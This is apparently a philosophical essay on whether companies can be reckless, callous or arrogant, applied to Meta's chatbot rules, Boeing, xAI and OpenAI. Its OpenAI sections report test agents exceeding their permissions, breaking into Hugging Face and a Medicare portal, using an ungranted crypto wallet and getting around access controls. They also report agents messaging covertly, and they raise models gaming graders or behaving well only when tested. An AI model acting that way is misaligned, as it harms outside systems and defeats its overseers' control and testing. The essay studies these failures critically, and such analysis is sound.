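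This theory requires less than functionalism does. Even if human compassion requires feeling, a company can have a corporate version of it. A weakness is that Baddorf and McKay don't specify how closely the corporate version must resemble the human one. For recklessness, though, the theory gives a fairly clear test. A reckless agent knows about the risk it takes. A company would have the equivalent of that knowledge if a report of the danger reached the people deciding and played the same role in their decision as awareness of danger plays in a person's. An official declaration that testing was adequate would not clear a launch team of recklessness if in practice the team worked from a report that the testing was inadequate.

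### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in a story that Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, more than 200 pages long, sets out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards. They allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed Meta's assistant to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer. The document included a caveat that permitted answers were not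 necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version. Senator Markey's office wrote to the company that the examples repeatedly involved children, although Meta purportedly bars children from its platforms.

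We can't say whether the people who approved the standards were callous without knowing what they were thinking. Perhaps a few of them were, or perhaps they openly agreed to tolerate such conversations, in which case an account based on joint commitment would apply to them. But the case could also be like ACME's. Lawyers might have checked for illegality, policy staff for political trouble and engineers for whether a model could follow the rule, while each group assumed that someone else had asked whether a chatbot should talk to a child in this way. Collins could call such a procedure callous even if everyone involved was conscientious. However, the chief ethicist also approved the standards, which makes this explanation less convincing, because asking that question would seem to be an ethicist's job.

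If Stone's reply is right, Meta had two sets of rules, one prohibiting what the other allowed. On Baddorf and McKay's theory, Meta's attitude was expressed by whichever set actually guided work at Meta. If contractors trained and graded chatbots by the standards while the stricter policies went unused on a website, Meta's working attitude was permissive, whatever its official one. If staff normally followed the policies and the offending passages were a drafting error that few people used, the document was bad, but Meta was not much disposed to be permissive. The permissive passages about race and false stories are some evidence against an isolated slip, because they suggest a broader habit of asking what Meta could tolerate.

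De Rooij and the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin offer a more practical test in *Real Life Collective Epistemic Virtue and Vice* (2022), which concerns how organisations handle knowledge. They ask whether an organisation puts people with suitable characters in each role, whether it supports good conduct, and whether it has remedies against bad conduct. Failing any one of these can be enough to produce vicious behaviour.

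They apply the test to Boeing. Two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor readings led software to push the nose down. On selection, they suggest that James McNerney, Boeing's chief executive from 2005 to 2015, lacked curiosity about the aviation industry, though they do not blame the crashes on that alone. Support for good conduct was also poor. Employees had questioned as early as 2015 whether the software should rely on a single sensor, and some who reported faults faced retaliation. The main remedy was weak too, because some of the federal safety regulator's representatives at Boeing were on Boeing's payroll.

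Meta's standards look weak on remedies. Approval by several departments should have caught passages like these, but they were corrected only after a reporter drew attention to them. De Rooij and de Bruin recommend asking people with no stake in a project to make the best case against it, and a sign-off without anyone in that role can easily become a formality. On selection, Meta did have an ethicist, but the title alone does not show that the person suited the job or had the power to do it.

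Evidence about support for good conduct came later, from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), internal documents in the case indicate that Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to companion chatbots that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls, which one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for. According to International Business Times UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*, Stone replied that the state's portrayal was inaccurate and relied on selective information. Poritz's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico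 AG’s Trial* (2026) reports that when the trial opened in February 2026, a lawyer for the state told the jury that Meta knew "youth safety is not its corporate priority".

If the state has presented the documents fairly, Meta's safety staff could raise concerns but had little influence over decisions. The standards alone suggest callousness or negligence, because they do not show that anyone knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. Approving access after a warning would look more like recklessness, and since Zuckerberg would have made that decision as chief executive, it would be Meta's decision as well as his. Even so, these few decisions about one family of products could reflect either a settled disregard for children's safety or the rushed and badly handled release of a new product.

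### What an AI company is for

Most people can tell without a theory that carelessness with children is bad, but other traits are harder to judge. Boldness may be a virtue in a film studio and a vice in a company that runs nuclear plants. To judge such traits, Collins starts from Aristotle's idea that a thing's virtues depend on what it is for. A good knife is sharp, for example, because knives are for cutting. On this view, we need to know what a corporation is for before we can say which of its traits are vices.

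Collins proposes to identify a company's purpose by starting from a list of things that make human lives go well, such as knowledge, friendship and happiness, and asking which of them that type of company serves. A school might serve knowledge, a bank might serve autonomy by giving people financial security, and a casino might serve play. A casino becomes vicious when it encourages addiction, because an addict is no longer playing. Collins rejects the view that a company's purpose is whatever it declares. If a company looked to its own declarations for guidance, its reasoning would be circular, and critics could not use a purpose to condemn the conduct that defines it. Requiring only that every company have some social purpose would also be inadequate, because a company could then do nearly anything it liked.

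AI companies do not fit this scheme neatly, because the same chatbot can tutor a pupil, write software and keep a lonely person company. Collins allows for companies that serve several goods, but a company that serves nearly all of them is answerable for nearly everything, and the goods can conflict. A chatbot that flatters its users, for example, may be pleasant company but a bad source of knowledge. Collins holds that such goods have no common measure, so no formula can determine how much flattery is too much. The standard works better when applied to one product at a time. A companion chatbot presumably exists for friendship or play, and sexualised conversation with a child corrupts both.

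A more serious difficulty for Collins's standard is that recklessness often harms people the company does not serve. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the problem was the harm to Hugging Face, not a failure to provide OpenAI's users with knowledge. The standard can account for the very worst outcomes, since a catastrophe would destroy whatever good the company exists to promote. But a lab could serve its own customers well while exposing strangers to smaller harms, and the standard does not obviously count that as a vice. Baddorf and McKay's theory handles such cases better. Carelessness about strangers is a vice in a person, so on their theory a corporate disposition that closely resembles it is a vice too, whatever the company's purpose.

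AI companies also put their purposes in writing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Collins's argument against self-declared purposes is weaker in such a case, because a company can certainly fail to live up to a purpose it published years earlier, whereas it can hardly fail to live up to one that critics infer from its conduct. De Rooij points out that Dutch companies must include their objectives in their articles of association, and that executives who act against those objectives risk being sued.

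Still, a mission to benefit humanity settles few disagreements. People at the company can cite it to justify launching quickly, because AI might cure diseases, or waiting, because AI might kill people. The company can also revise its mission or decide for itself what the words require. A charter does help with honesty. If a company raises money and recruits staff by making a promise and then drops the promise, its funders and staff have reason to feel betrayed, and Collins notes that people do feel betrayed when a company suddenly claims to serve some other purpose.

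### Whether rules and routines can deserve blame

Fricker objects that bare procedures have no will. In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* she compares them to a skeleton, which needs people's activity as its flesh. Functionalists can accept most of this, since Meta's standards would have harmed nobody if nobody had applied them. On the functionalist view, the whole company, including the people who carry out its rules, has something like a will. But Fricker thinks some of those people must have the vice, or at least go along with it, while Collins thinks this isn't necessary. A contractor might mark chatbot answers according to the standards, find some of them distasteful and assume that experts have thought it through. If most of the people involved were like this, Fricker would have to look for the vice among those who approved the rules, and might not find it there either.

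But if functionalism counts even a thermostat as an agent, being an agent can't be enough to deserve blame. De Rooij therefore adds requirements for a full virtue or vice. The company must reliably respond to good or bad reasons, or culpably fail to act on good ones, even when it has competing motives. For the company to deserve much praise or blame, the trait must also have grown out of routines that it developed over time. De Rooij compares these routines to a person's habits, because staff repeat them, adjust them after successes and failures, and sometimes learn the wrong lesson. The energy company Enron had a thorough ethics code and an extensive programme of good works, yet it slid gradually into fraud as employees got used to breaking one norm after another.

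These additions distinguish a company from a thermostat, but they do not require anyone to mean well. De Rooij imagines that IKEA adopts a recycling programme for the sake of the environment. The programme can be virtuous even if the warehouse workers who flatten the cardboard don't care about the environment. Fricker has objected to relying on bonuses and promotions to encourage good conduct, because people who do good for a bonus are not acting from a good motive. De Rooij answers that the company's motive counts, not theirs. This is hard to accept in the extreme case of virtue, where a company is kind although nobody who works there is, but it is easier to accept for vice. A family that has lost its savings to a callous claims process has a complaint against the insurer, whether or not anyone who works there is callous.

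In *Virtuous Collective Attention*, the philosopher Isabel Kaeslin (2024) takes a position between the two. She keeps Fricker's idea that a group must be committed to a good end, but attaches the commitment to roles, which different people can fill over time. She argues that policies and procedures do for a group what settled inclinations do for a person, because they keep it acting on its commitment whatever each member feels. Aristotle distinguished people who eat healthily by fighting their craving for sweets from people who no longer crave them, and thought only the latter fully virtuous. On this view, an AI company that promises caution but has to win the argument for it again before every launch is at best like the person still fighting the craving.

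Cordell would rather speak of desirable structural features than of group virtues. If virtue requires the ability to reflect on what is worth doing, Cordell argues, groups do not seem to have that ability. If virtue does not require it, so-called group virtues are too unlike human ones to share the name. Baddorf and McKay dispute both claims. They place good qualities on a scale, with human virtue at one end and qualities that are not at all agent-like, such as a knife's sharpness, at the other. A company may fall short of the human end and still be much closer to it than a knife is. A company may also be able to reflect, when someone in it has the job of thinking about its values and its decisions respond to that person's conclusions.

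Disdain and admiration make sense towards something with a character, as Baddorf and McKay point out, but hardly towards a reporting line. Talk of character also leads people to expect similar conduct in future. Deleting the bad passages from Meta's standards fixed the problem if they were the only thing wrong, but if they came from callousness, similar passages will appear in other documents until something deeper changes. Critics can use both vocabularies, though Cordell's is better for the repair itself, because a company can follow the instruction "give the child-safety team a veto", whereas "be less callous" doesn't specify what to do.

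### Character under pressure

Psychologists have found that people's conduct depends heavily on small features of their situation. In an experiment at Princeton Theological Seminary, people in a hurry were less likely to help someone in need. Some philosophers conclude that people do not have the stable traits that virtue and vice require, and de Rooij asks whether the same is true of groups. Some evidence suggests that it is. Sports teams do better at home, though a skilled team should not depend much on the crowd. By one estimate, playing at home raises an NBA basketball team's chance of winning by 20.4 per cent.

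The philosopher Per Sandin has suggested that this worry does not apply to companies, because their structures protect them from individual whims. De Rooij is less sure. Boeing's structure had worked well for decades of slow, expensive projects, but in 2011 the success of a new Airbus model put Boeing under great pressure to update its own aircraft quickly, and it became less careful, as people do when they are hurried. Volkswagen was praised for its ethics before competition in the American market helped cause its emissions scandal.

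One answer is to expect a company's traits to hold only in the work it does, since companies do a limited range of things. As de Ridder puts it, groups are not "all-purpose cognizers". Boeing needs to be careful with aircraft, and it does not matter whether it would also be careful with children or money. De Rooij thinks that such local traits are enough for praise and blame. But this does not help Boeing much, because the pressure from Airbus arose in its work on aircraft. If Boeing became less careful under that pressure, it lacked even the local virtue.

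The evidence is less of a problem for vice. Baddorf and McKay observe that most careless drivers do not crash on any given trip, and that when they do crash, a small change would often have prevented it. They are still careless, because they do too little to avoid crashing. A vice also does not have to show itself in calm conditions. An AI lab that tests its models thoroughly when it is ahead, but cuts testing short whenever a rival announces something new, behaves very differently from month to month. Its disposition could still be entirely stable, and an observer could detect it by comparing several rushed and unrushed launches.

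## How a company can be reckless when no member is

A lab that cuts its testing short whenever a rival announces something new takes more risk than it otherwise would, but it is reckless only if it is aware of the risk, the risk is substantial and nothing justifies it. These conditions are easy to show for a taxi driver who jumps a rising bridge, because the same person sees the danger, weighs it and presses the accelerator. In a company, different people may do each of these things, so the company can be reckless even if nobody who works there is.

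### Awareness, risk and justification

Under Baddorf and McKay's theory, a company knows about a danger if a report of it reached the people making the decision and affected them as awareness would affect a person. A launch committee that reads about a serious fault, discusses it and launches anyway meets this test. A committee that refuses to open the report because it expects bad news arguably meets it too, since it must already suspect what the report contains. This test is better than counting any employee's knowledge as the company's. In a company of several thousand people, almost any fact the company might need is known to at least one employee, so an accident could count as reckless because of an intern's email that nobody read. The test is also better than counting only the chief executive's knowledge, which would let a company avoid blame by keeping bad news from one person.

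A company can be reckless without knowing exactly what will go wrong. The taxi driver knows only that this jump might fail. Similarly, a lab can be reckless about a break-in that surprised all its staff if those in charge knew its models had a substantial chance of breaking in somewhere. But very general knowledge is not enough, since every car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, and not every car maker is reckless.

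Whether a risk is substantial depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A 1 per cent chance that everyone in a car dies is a substantial risk, unlike a 1 per cent chance that a chatbot misspells a name. For a company, it also depends on which decisions are counted together, because risks that are small for each team may add up to a large one for the company.

Whether a risk is justified depends on what it achieves, who bears it and whether there was a safer way to achieve the same thing. Sincerely believing the risk is worth taking is no defence. A driver who thinks saving five minutes is worth a 1 per cent chance of killing the passengers is still reckless, and a board can't clear itself by recording in its minutes that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

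A single launch that meets all these conditions is a reckless act, but it isn't enough to show that the company has a vice. To show that, the critic has to find something in the company that would produce similar launches again, such as a voting rule, a way of setting risk limits or a habit of losing warnings.

### A board that votes against its own judgment

Suppose three directors, A, B and C, must decide whether to launch a model. They disagree about whether the risk is substantial and about whether a substantial risk would be unjustified.

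| | Is the risk substantial? | Would a substantial risk be unjustified? | Vote on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Against |
| B | Yes | No | For |
| C | No | Yes | For |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | For |

B thinks the risk is large but worth taking, perhaps because the model will help hospitals defend themselves against hackers. C would never accept a large risk but trusts the test results and thinks this one is small. The board approves the launch by two votes to one. Yet a majority of the board thinks the risk is large, and a majority thinks a large risk would be unjustified. Only the director who voted against the launch holds both views.

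The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts where several judges sit together, and List and Pettit use it to argue that a group's views can differ from its members' views. The pattern need not be rare. If each director were equally likely to give any of the four possible pairs of answers, a board of three would have 64 equally likely combinations, and six of them, or about 9 per cent, would produce the pattern. On a very large board the figure would approach 25 per cent. These figures do not estimate how often the pattern occurs on real boards, because real directors share information and influence each other.

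B may be reckless, though, which weakens the example. B knows the risk is substantial and votes to take it anyway. Believing that a risk is justified is no defence, so B is reckless if the risk is in fact unjustified. The table shows only that neither B nor C was reckless judged by their own beliefs.

Changing the questions removes this weakness. Suppose the directors ask whether the model can carry out serious cyberattacks and whether outsiders could get around its safeguards, and the launch is dangerous only if both answers are yes. With the same pattern of answers, B and C each sincerely think the launch is safe, for different reasons, and neither knowingly takes a risk. But a majority has accepted each of the facts that make it dangerous. If the chair recorded both majority answers in the minutes before the vote, the board could hardly claim that it did not know. If the directors voted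 only on the launch, the case against the board is much weaker, because the board never took a view on either fact and someone would have to work out its "awareness" afterwards by polling its members.

A board can avoid the problem by voting on the reasons and letting the decision follow from them. The launch would then not go ahead, although two of the three directors want it. To get the decision they want, directors might then misreport their views on the reasons. A milder remedy is for the chair to read out the majority's answers before confirming a launch and ask the board to explain any mismatch. A board that knows about the mismatch and regularly launches anyway has something much closer to a vice than one that did so once by accident.

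### Five small risks

A company can also take a large risk because several teams each take a small one. Suppose its policy is that no team may accept more than a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. Five teams work on a release, and each accepts a 2 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 0.904. The company has therefore accepted about a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one serious failure, nearly twice the limit, even though every team stayed within it.

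The total passes 5 per cent once a third team is included. If the failures were not independent, the total could be as low as 2 per cent, if a single shared fault caused all five, or as high as 10 per cent, if no two could happen together. Limiting each team to 1 per cent would keep the total at or below 5 per cent in every case. Häggström's warning about a long series of releases uses the same arithmetic, but here the risks build up within a single release, where they are easier to miss because no team sees the others' figures.

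The company's total risk may still be justified. If each team's 2 per cent risk brought a separate, worthwhile benefit, the benefits add up as well as the risks. But teams often justify their risks by the same benefit. If each of the five justifies its shortcut by the need to keep the launch date, the company has taken five risks to keep one date. Each team's reasoning might be acceptable if its shortcut were the only one.

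It also doesn't follow that the company took the risk knowingly. If nobody did the multiplication, nobody knew the total, and the company was negligent in not giving anyone that job. If an executive knew the total and approved the release, the company was aware of the risk, but that executive may well be reckless too. It is rarer for a company to be reckless when no member is. The most likely case is one where a committee has the total in front of it but approves each of the five figures separately because each is within the limit, and treats the total as somebody else's concern.

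### When each person knows one piece

Knowledge of a danger can also be divided among people who never share what they know. One engineer knows that a model has become good at finding security flaws. Another knows that the test environment has a weak point, and a third knows that nobody is monitoring the tests. None of them has reason to panic, but anyone who knew all three facts would stop the tests at once.

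It is tempting to add up what the three know and conclude that the company knew. But no decision at the company responded to the combined danger, because nobody making a decision had heard of it. On the test for awareness, the company was unaware and therefore at most negligent. It was negligent if it ought to have had some way of bringing the three facts together, as a company testing dangerous software surely should. (Courts have their own rules about combining what employees know.)

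Divided knowledge becomes recklessness when the people in charge know warnings get lost and carry on regardless. A driver who misses a pedestrian while looking at a phone is usually negligent. A driver who sets off knowing the windscreen is covered in ice is reckless about whatever is behind it, even though he sees no more than the first driver. A company that carries on after discovering that its warnings don't reach the right people is reckless in the same way, because it knows it is likely to miss a danger, even if it doesn't know which one.

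Fricker could object that all these examples are chance combinations, and so only a "shadow" of vice. She is probably right about the first time such a combination occurs. But once a board has seen its votes conflict with its reasons, or a company has seen small risks or lost warnings add up to an accident, the combination is no longer due to chance. If the company then keeps the arrangement, it does so knowingly, and someone with the power to change it usually shares the blame.

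### Robinson's charge and OpenAI's summer

David Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches before he published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that "the time for trial and error is over". Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* adds that he thought the recent mistakes were typical because of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". A Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, reports that he found staff too rushed to consider major changes. He wanted labs to borrow methods from aviation and nuclear power and, before building much stronger models, to develop a science of making models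 behave safely when nobody is watching.

Robinson's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, a real case of divided knowledge. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one internal team noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an improvised message board, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents disrupted an internal service, the security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it found and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not know what the other team had seen in May, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

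In the technical report, as Axios quotes it, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is close to an admission of negligence, because it implies that staff ought to have acted on the warnings and didn't.

The argument for recklessness depends on how OpenAI set up the tests. It was measuring how well its models could hack, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but admits that it did not do so in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Testing a model's ability to attack computers without watching what it attacks looks like a risk that somebody must have understood.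 OpenAI's best answer is that it had tested the isolated environment where the models ran and believed it would contain them. If the people in charge had good grounds for that belief, they were not aware of a substantial risk. The May observations undermine those grounds, but apparently not for the people making the decisions in July.

The on-call staff in June are harder to classify. They knew about suspicious activity and let the test continue, but they may not have understood the danger behind the alert. If they had grown used to such alerts, this could be what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a standard come to seem acceptable.

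### The Medicare breach

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents acting against instructions or without permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June, and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model made a payment with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its access.

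The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal is the best documented of these incidents because the government later released its correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered to brief the agency's security staff.

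As far as the documents show, nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach during the first 54 days of this delay, so the company can't have been reckless in keeping quiet, though it may have been negligent in not noticing sooner. The next 29 days reflect worse on the company, because its security team now knew that a government system had a weakness that someone else might have exploited, and the agency, which did not know about it, could not repair it. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that it had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

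Even so, the month's delay does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knowingly left the portal exposed. The team was working through a huge backlog of incidents, and the email may have had to pass through several departments, each of which thought another was dealing with it. That would be another case of divided knowledge, or more precisely of divided responsibility. It would be different if a manager knew the portal was still vulnerable and chose to wait. Some of the delay also happened in Canberra, where Services Australia did not see the email for about a day and a half and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days.

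OpenAI's disclosures count partly in its favour. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required the company to disclose such incidents, although the European Union's AI Act might. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had reason to keep quiet about a breach that nobody else had noticed.

### OpenAI's reply

The Express Tribune reports that a spokesperson answered Robinson by saying "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) supports this claim. It reports that in the weeks around his resignation, OpenAI shelved the model that had failed its safety tests, stopped training its most advanced models, and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. These steps took time and money, and a company that habitually ignored known dangers would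 be unlikely to take them. Robinson could reply that they came only after a public embarrassment, and that a careful company would have stopped in June.

A later failure is worse for OpenAI because by then it knew that its staff were slow to act on warnings and could no longer plead ignorance. In August, OpenAI had announced that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. When the strengthened safeguards failed and the automatic shutdown did not work, staff took two and a half hours after the alarm to stop the run by hand, 华尔街见闻 reports. If that alarm was among the most severe, they took five times as long as the rule allowed.

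Someone at the top of OpenAI also knew about the larger danger. Robinson cites Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 and sits on the committee with the final say on safety decisions. Christiano had warned that rapid progress in AI carries a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If the committee approves a dangerous step, OpenAI will find it hard to claim that nobody in charge understood the danger, though his warning does not show that he or the committee approved anything reckless.

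The evidence from the summer supports negligence better than recklessness. Warnings existed, but there is little sign that the people who let the tests continue had connected them. Repeating the failure after the August report is closer to recklessness, though OpenAI had added safeguards it expected to work and later tightened its controls further. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. That does not excuse OpenAI, but it is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's character is the whole explanation.

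### The case for learning from small failures

Iterative deployment, which Robinson attacks, has a serious defence. No laboratory test can anticipate everything that millions of people will do with a system. A company that releases a series of slightly better models meets each new problem while the models are still fairly weak, and gives the public, other companies and governments time to adapt. If it instead kept its models secret until it felt sure of them, it would make its first public mistakes with a much more powerful system. Even the industries Robinson admires learned partly from their mistakes. Flying is safe today largely because investigators spent decades finding out why aircraft crashed, and made airlines and manufacturers act on their findings.

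OpenAI similarly defends its response to the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, which it calls a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The damage was limited, and the company investigated the break-in with outside help and published what it learned. On this view, the break-in was a minor disaster that might prevent a major one later.

Whether learning from each release makes a company safer depends on how fast the potential damage grows. Suppose that what a company learns from each release halves the chance of a serious failure in the next one, but that each new model is powerful enough to do three times as much damage if it fails. The expected damage (the chance of failure multiplied by the damage it would do) then rises by half with every release. After five releases, it is about 7.6 times what it was, even though failures have become much rarer. If the potential damage only doubled each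 time, the expected damage would stay the same. Robinson and OpenAI can therefore agree that the company learns from its mistakes and still disagree about whether it is getting safer.

Trial and error also requires someone to notice the error. The Medicare breach happened about three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and a small failure like that should have taught OpenAI something before July, but nobody at the company noticed it until the review in August. Worse, the models may have learned from failures that their makers missed. Forlini describes an automated grader that did not consistently mark a model down for getting around a website's access controls. She quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it and makes it more likely. Robinson worries that models are getting better at recognising tests and might behave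 well only during them. A company would then wrongly conclude from its trials that a model was safe.

Some failures also leave nobody able to learn from them. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it can't recall a model that has copied itself onto other people's computers or helped someone start an epidemic. For harms like these, any useful lessons must come beforehand, from theory or from smaller failures that are similar enough.

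Who bears the cost matters too. People who use a new chatbot have some idea that it may make mistakes, and they can stop using it. Hugging Face and Services Australia never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiments. A defender can say that they benefit from the lessons like everyone else, but that is a much weaker justification than consent, particularly when better monitoring would have taught OpenAI the same lesson without a break-in. (Strictly speaking, these were failures of testing rather than deployment, since the models were not yet public. Robinson's point survives, because the habit of going ahead and repairing the safeguards afterwards seems to have been the same in both.)

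### The dispute over Grok 4

OpenAI's critics can examine its failures because the company published them. A year earlier, critics of xAI had almost nothing to examine, because the company released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without the safety report that leading labs usually publish with a new model. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this reckless, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both worked for competitors, and the industry's record was mixed. Google, for example, had labelled the early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and published its report about three weeks after making the model available.

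Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, responded that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But xAI did not publish the results at the time. On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, it published a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. The card covered how readily Grok 4 helped with harmful requests, how often it was dishonest and how much knowledge it had that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

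The card answered part of the criticism by showing that xAI was not indifferent to what its model could do. It could not show that the company had good evidence of safety at launch, because a report published in August may include tests that staff ran or safeguards that they added after July. If xAI had reassuring results before the launch, its fault was secrecy rather than recklessness. If the results were alarming and the company launched without adequate safeguards, the charge of recklessness was right. If the important tests came afterwards, xAI was negligent, or reckless if someone there knew that the tests were missing and decided to launch without them.

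Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so it is easier to prove against a lab that tests thoroughly, keeps records and appoints worried people to its board than against one that doesn't look for risks and can plead ignorance. Treating recklessness as always worse than negligence would therefore reward the second lab. A better way to compare the two is to ask why the second lab didn't look. If its managers avoided testing because they feared what they would find, or because the results might delay the launch, they knowingly took a risk by staying ignorant.

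## Arrogance and other failures in how a company handles knowledge

When a lab's managers skip a test because they fear the result, the lab has a fault even if the model turns out to be safe. Philosophers call this sort of fault an epistemic vice, a trait that makes it harder to gain, share or keep knowledge.

Some philosophers think a trait is an epistemic vice if it regularly leads to ignorance or error. Others think it must also involve a bad motive, such as caring more about comfort than truth. Fricker's 2021 chapter *Institutional Epistemic Vices* counts both kinds of failure as vices, provided the institution is to blame. Her example of failure without a bad motive is a school that never replaces its online homework system, so pupils get no homework. After ten years the teachers have become lazy about sharing information, though the school's values are supposedly as good as ever. This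 is open to doubt, since a school that cared much about sharing information would probably have replaced the system within ten years.

Even so, the distinction affects how to fix the problem. In *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* (2021), the philosopher Ian James Kidd compares two government departments that keep publishing inaccurate and incomplete information about themselves. The first has outdated systems and no clear rules about accuracy. The second is hiding embarrassing facts, including how badly the government has underfunded it. Their reports could be identical, but a new database would help only the first department, because it was trying to tell the truth.

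### Four epistemic vices in business

Epistemic malevolence is deliberate opposition to other people's knowledge. Tobacco companies are the standard example. One executive declared, "Doubt is our product," and the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the industry, unable to deny the scientific consensus that smoke was dangerous, paid experts to make the findings look inconclusive.

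Epistemic insouciance is a casual indifference to whether one's beliefs are true or well supported. The journalist Naomi Klein describes an advertising director who advised a marketing team never to visit the factories that made the products, because what they learned there would make the adverts harder to write.

Hubris is an inflated confidence in one's own knowledge or authority. A property tycoon might assume that success in business is enough preparation for running a country. Hubris can also be the belief that one doesn't need to know something, as when executives ridicule the concerns of their own social responsibility department.

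Epistemic injustice is Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, for example by believing them less because of prejudice. A manager who refuses to believe an employee's account of a disability may commit it, as may colleagues who ignore a woman's suggestion until a man repeats it.

These vices can be hard to tell apart from outside a company. A lab that releases a model without a safety report might be hiding bad results, or it might not care what the tests would show. Its leaders might think their own judgement is enough, or they might have dismissed the people who asked for a report as not real engineers. It took thousands of internal documents, released through whistleblowers and lawsuits, to establish that tobacco executives knew they were deceiving the public. Critics of an AI company rarely have evidence like that, so they should be slow to accuse it of malevolence.

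### What arrogance would be in a company

Arrogance is close to hubris, and de Rooij and de Bruin's *Real Life Collective Epistemic Virtue and Vice* treats it as a standard example of an epistemic vice. In a person, it involves both an attitude, such as a sense of superiority, and a way of thinking, such as dismissing objections before hearing them out. The philosopher Quassim Cassam holds that neither can be fully explained without the other. In a review of Cassam's *Vices of the Mind*, Alessandra Tanesini suggests that attitudes are more basic, so that people think arrogantly because of how they regard themselves and others.

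If Tanesini is right, a dismissive procedure is not enough to make a company arrogant. A lab might ignore fault reports from the public because nobody has the job of reading them. That makes the lab disorganised, but it is arrogant if it never gave anyone the job because its managers take for granted that outsiders have nothing to teach them. The lab need not feel superior, as long as this assumption guides what it does, such as whose reports it answers.

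The British Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, seems to have had this kind of attitude. Carel and Kidd (2021), in *Institutional Opacity, Epistemic Vulnerability, and Institutional Testimonial Justice*, discuss its treatment of the Windrush generation, British-Caribbean people who had moved to Britain between 1948 and 1971. The department denied them various legal rights, and many had to leave the country. In 2020 an official report by Wendy Williams found a "cultural resistance to hearing a contrary view" and a culture that "often defends, deflects and dismisses criticism". These findings are better evidence of arrogance than the department's wrong decisions, because they describe how it treated people who could have corrected it.

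In an AI company, four kinds of conduct would suggest the same disposition, though each can also be innocent.

| Conduct | Observable sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting outsiders' evidence | The company rejects an outside finding without checking it, then accepts it from its own staff | Its staff really do know the model better |
| Exempting itself from standards it asks of others | It criticises rivals for launching without a safety report, then does so itself | Its own model is much weaker and poses less risk |
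| Controlling how others examine it | It decides what evaluators test and what they may publish | It has to protect trade secrets or dangerous information |
| Not revising its views after error | It makes the same confident claims after a failure as before | The failure was a fluke, and the claims are still well supported |

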